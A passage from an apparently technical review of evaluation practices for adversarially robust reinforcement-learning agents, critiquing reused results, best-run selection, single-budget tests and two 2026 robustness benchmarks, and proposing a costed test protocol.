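Reusing a reported result is reasonable as long as nobody counts the copies as independent evidence. The same SA-PPO clean return on Hopper, about 3,705 with a standard deviation of 2, appears in the 2020 results, the 2021 results and those of Sun and colleagues. A reader who thought these came from three separately trained agents would underestimate the uncertainty about the method by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

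Copying results may also combine different agents in a single row. Sun and colleagues say that they attacked agents released with the 2020 paper, but that paper has no PPO agents for Ant or HalfCheetah, so at least some must have come from elsewhere. The 2020 and 2021 attack results on Walker2d may also come from different agents, which makes it unclear how much more PA-AD lowered the return than earlier attacks did. PA-AD reduced the return to 1,042, which is 64 percent below the previous worst of 2,908 if it attacked the 2021 agent, or 50 percent below the previous worst of 2,076 if it attacked the 2020 agent.

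In the 2021 results, an agent trained under the critic attack has exactly the same mean return and standard deviation with and without that attack, on both Walker2d (4,058 ± 1,410) and Ant (3,469 ± 1,139). Someone probably pasted the clean figures into the attack column. The error doesn't affect the agent's worst return, which came from the SA-RL attack on both robots, but it would affect an average across attacks.

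Attacking newly trained agents avoids most of these problems. Nakanishi and colleagues did this in their comparison, and Li and colleagues apparently did so for Ant and HalfCheetah, though perhaps not for Hopper and Walker2d.

### One agent for a noisy training process

Picking the best training run exaggerates how well a method usually performs, because runs vary so much. If the lowest returns under attack from separate runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 500, the best of five runs will average about 580 points above the mean, and the best of 21 about 940.

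Both the 2021 researchers and Li and colleagues avoided this bias by reporting the median agent's results. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 plots are even more informative because they show the spread over all runs.

Reporting only the median agent leaves out how uncertain the median is. With 21 independent runs, as in 2021, the interval between the scores of the 6th- and 16th-ranked agents contains the method's true median about 97 percent of the time. The 2021 team could have reported that interval for the four attacks they ran on every agent. They ran SA-RL only on the median agent, and an agent that ranks in the middle under RS may rank elsewhere under SA-RL.

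In their paper on the bound, Andam and colleagues instead swept over training settings, kept the agents with good clean returns, ran the full set of attacks on those, and reported the agent that did best. This is a reasonable way to estimate how good an agent someone could deploy after a thorough search, but it doesn't estimate the result of a typical run, so their SA-PPO figures aren't directly comparable with the 2021 medians. Using the same attacks to choose the agent and to report its return also favors agents whose weaknesses those attacks happened to miss. Testing the chosen agent against a new set of attackers would correct this.

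### Tests at a single budget

Most robot studies attack an agent at exactly the budget used in its training. Andam and colleagues defend this practice on the fair grounds that standard budgets keep results comparable across papers. But a test at one budget can't distinguish an agent that degrades slowly from one that collapses just beyond that budget.

Sun and colleagues tested two RoadRunner agents trained with the RADIAL penalty. One uses DQN and the other uses A3C, which learns a policy directly.

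| Agent | Clean | PA-AD at 1/255 | PA-AD at 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN | 39,102 | 38,214 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-A3C | 30,854 | 30,550 | 29,768 |

Testing at a single attack budget can overstate robustness. At a budget of 1/255, RADIAL-DQN looks better than RADIAL-A3C on every measure, but at 3/255 it keeps only 3 percent of its score, while RADIAL-A3C keeps 96 percent. A single-budget test would also miss SA-DQN's collapse on Pong between 3/255 and 5/255.

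The RoadRunner result also shows how weak attacks and narrow budgets can compound to overstate robustness. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a RADIAL-DQN agent at 3/255 with ten PGD steps, and it scored 39,560. Sun and colleagues used 30 steps with the same objective and got 9,808. PA-AD reduced the score to 1,366.

### The benchmarks of 2026

Two benchmarks published in June 2026 were designed to standardize robustness tests. Neither tests SA-PPO or SA-DQN, and neither includes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't detect the kind of weakness that SA-RL and PA-AD exposed.

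In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a library for testing DQN, PPO and SAC agents and apply it to a lunar-landing task and a highway-driving task. Its three gradient attacks are single-step FGSM, PGD, and JSMA, which changes only the few most influential coordinates. Its defenses process observations before they reach a trained agent, for example by averaging the last three. Mohan and colleagues ran 115,200 episodes, but used only three evaluation seeds per setting and one trained agent for each algorithm and task.

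Their published score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area without an attack, so a score of 1 means no loss. They report it for each attack separately, without a worst-case column, though a reader can take the minimum. For the undefended SAC agent on the lunar-landing task, the three scores are 0.967, 0.590 and 0.802, which average 0.786. The library can also report CVaR and the worst percentile of returns, but it computes both over episodes, so these metrics describe bad episodes under a given attack and don't identify the worst attack.

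An area score can hide a collapse at the largest budget. With tested budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, an agent that loses nothing up to 0.025 and everything at 0.05 would score 0.75 if straight lines connect the points.

Some scores in the benchmark are above 1. The PPO agent on the lunar-landing task scores between 1.28 and 1.47 without a defense. Mohan and colleagues rightly warn that this isn't robustness, because the agent was weak to begin with and small perturbations sometimes helped it. The PPO agent on the highway task scores exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defense, including two defenses that badly damage the SAC agent. An agent that takes the same action whatever it observes would produce that result.

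Scores for different algorithms aren't comparable either. For discrete actions, the library limits the change to each coordinate to ε, but for continuous actions it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to ε. The highway task has 25 coordinates, so a perturbation can reach a length of 5ε against a discrete-action agent but only ε against a SAC agent, which uses continuous actions. This may help explain why gradient attacks hardly affected the SAC agent.

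*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests four agents of the Dreamer family on 20 simulated control and manipulation tasks. The agents act from camera images and learn an internal model of how their surroundings change. The five attacks target the agent's action distribution, uncertainty, value estimate, internal state and prediction consistency. Each attack follows gradients at the current frame for one or ten steps.

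This benchmark handles two problems well. It divides every agent's area score by a fixed constant for the task suite, so an agent gets no credit for a poor clean return. When it attacks defended agents, it also includes their image processing in the gradient calculation and reports how much of the apparent protection disappears.

The headline score is still an average over budgets, tasks and the two search methods, so an agent that scores 0.9 under the one-step attack and 0.3 under the ten-step attack is reported as 0.6. Zhang, Tan and colleagues say that attacking every frame evaluates the "fundamental robustness limit" of these agents. That claim is too strong because the attacks don't plan ahead. They cite another project, WMAttack, whose automated search over attack settings found stronger attacks than manual choices did.

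### A test protocol and its cost

For simulated robots, a protocol that avoids these problems could combine the 2021 procedure with later improvements:

1. Tune the vanilla agent and the regularized one equally hard. Then train 21 new agents of each kind at the chosen settings.
2. Run random noise, MAD and RS on all of them, with 30 critics for RS. Print every agent's clean return and lowest attack return.
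3. Rank the agents of each kind by lowest return and take the 6th, 11th and 16th. Against each, train 100 SA-RL and 100 PA-AD attackers, with a separate search over settings for every agent. Train half of the SA-RL attackers with PPO and half with SAC.
4. Run the strongest attacker of each type again on 200 new episodes and report that result.
5. Repeat step 3 for the median agents at half and at twice the training budget, and train new attackers for each budget.
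6. Report the clean return and worst attack return in points, with the number of attackers and the sorted returns they left. CVaR can go next to the worst case but shouldn't replace it.

For Atari agents, certificates should come first, since they can make some of the attack tests unnecessary.

Training the learned attackers takes most of the computing time. Sun and colleagues timed this training on an older graphics card, the RTX 2080 Ti. They give no SA-RL time for Hopper, so the table uses the Walker2d time as an estimate.

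| Robot | Hours per SA-RL attacker | Hours per PA-AD attacker | Hours for 100 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.92 (assumed) | 1.43 | 335 |
| Walker2d | 1.92 | 1.46 | 338 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.76 | 1.40 | 316 |
| Ant | 4.88 | 3.76 | 864 |

Attacking one agent on each robot takes about 1,850 hours. Step 3 covers three agents of each of two kinds, which takes about 11,100 hours, and step 5 adds 7,400. Eight such cards would need about 97 days. The estimate excludes training the agents and assumes SAC attackers take no longer than PPO ones, which is probably optimistic.

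Stopping weak attackers early would make this more practical. If each attacker trains for a fifth of the usual steps and only the best tenth continue, the computation falls by 72 percent and the eight cards need about 27 days. The selection should rank SA-RL and PA-AD attackers separately, because PA-AD does damage from the start while SA-RL begins at about the level of random noise. Early stopping may still discard a slow-learning attacker that would have become the strongest.

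Failed attacks cannot prove that an agent is robust, however many are tried. If 200 attackers with randomly chosen settings all fail, the share of successful settings is below about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. A share below that limit can still include a damaging attack. On Walker2d, only 1 of 216 SA-RL settings (0.5 percent) succeeded, but it cut the return by more than half. The limit also applies only to the attack algorithms and ranges of settings searched, not to new kinds of attackers.
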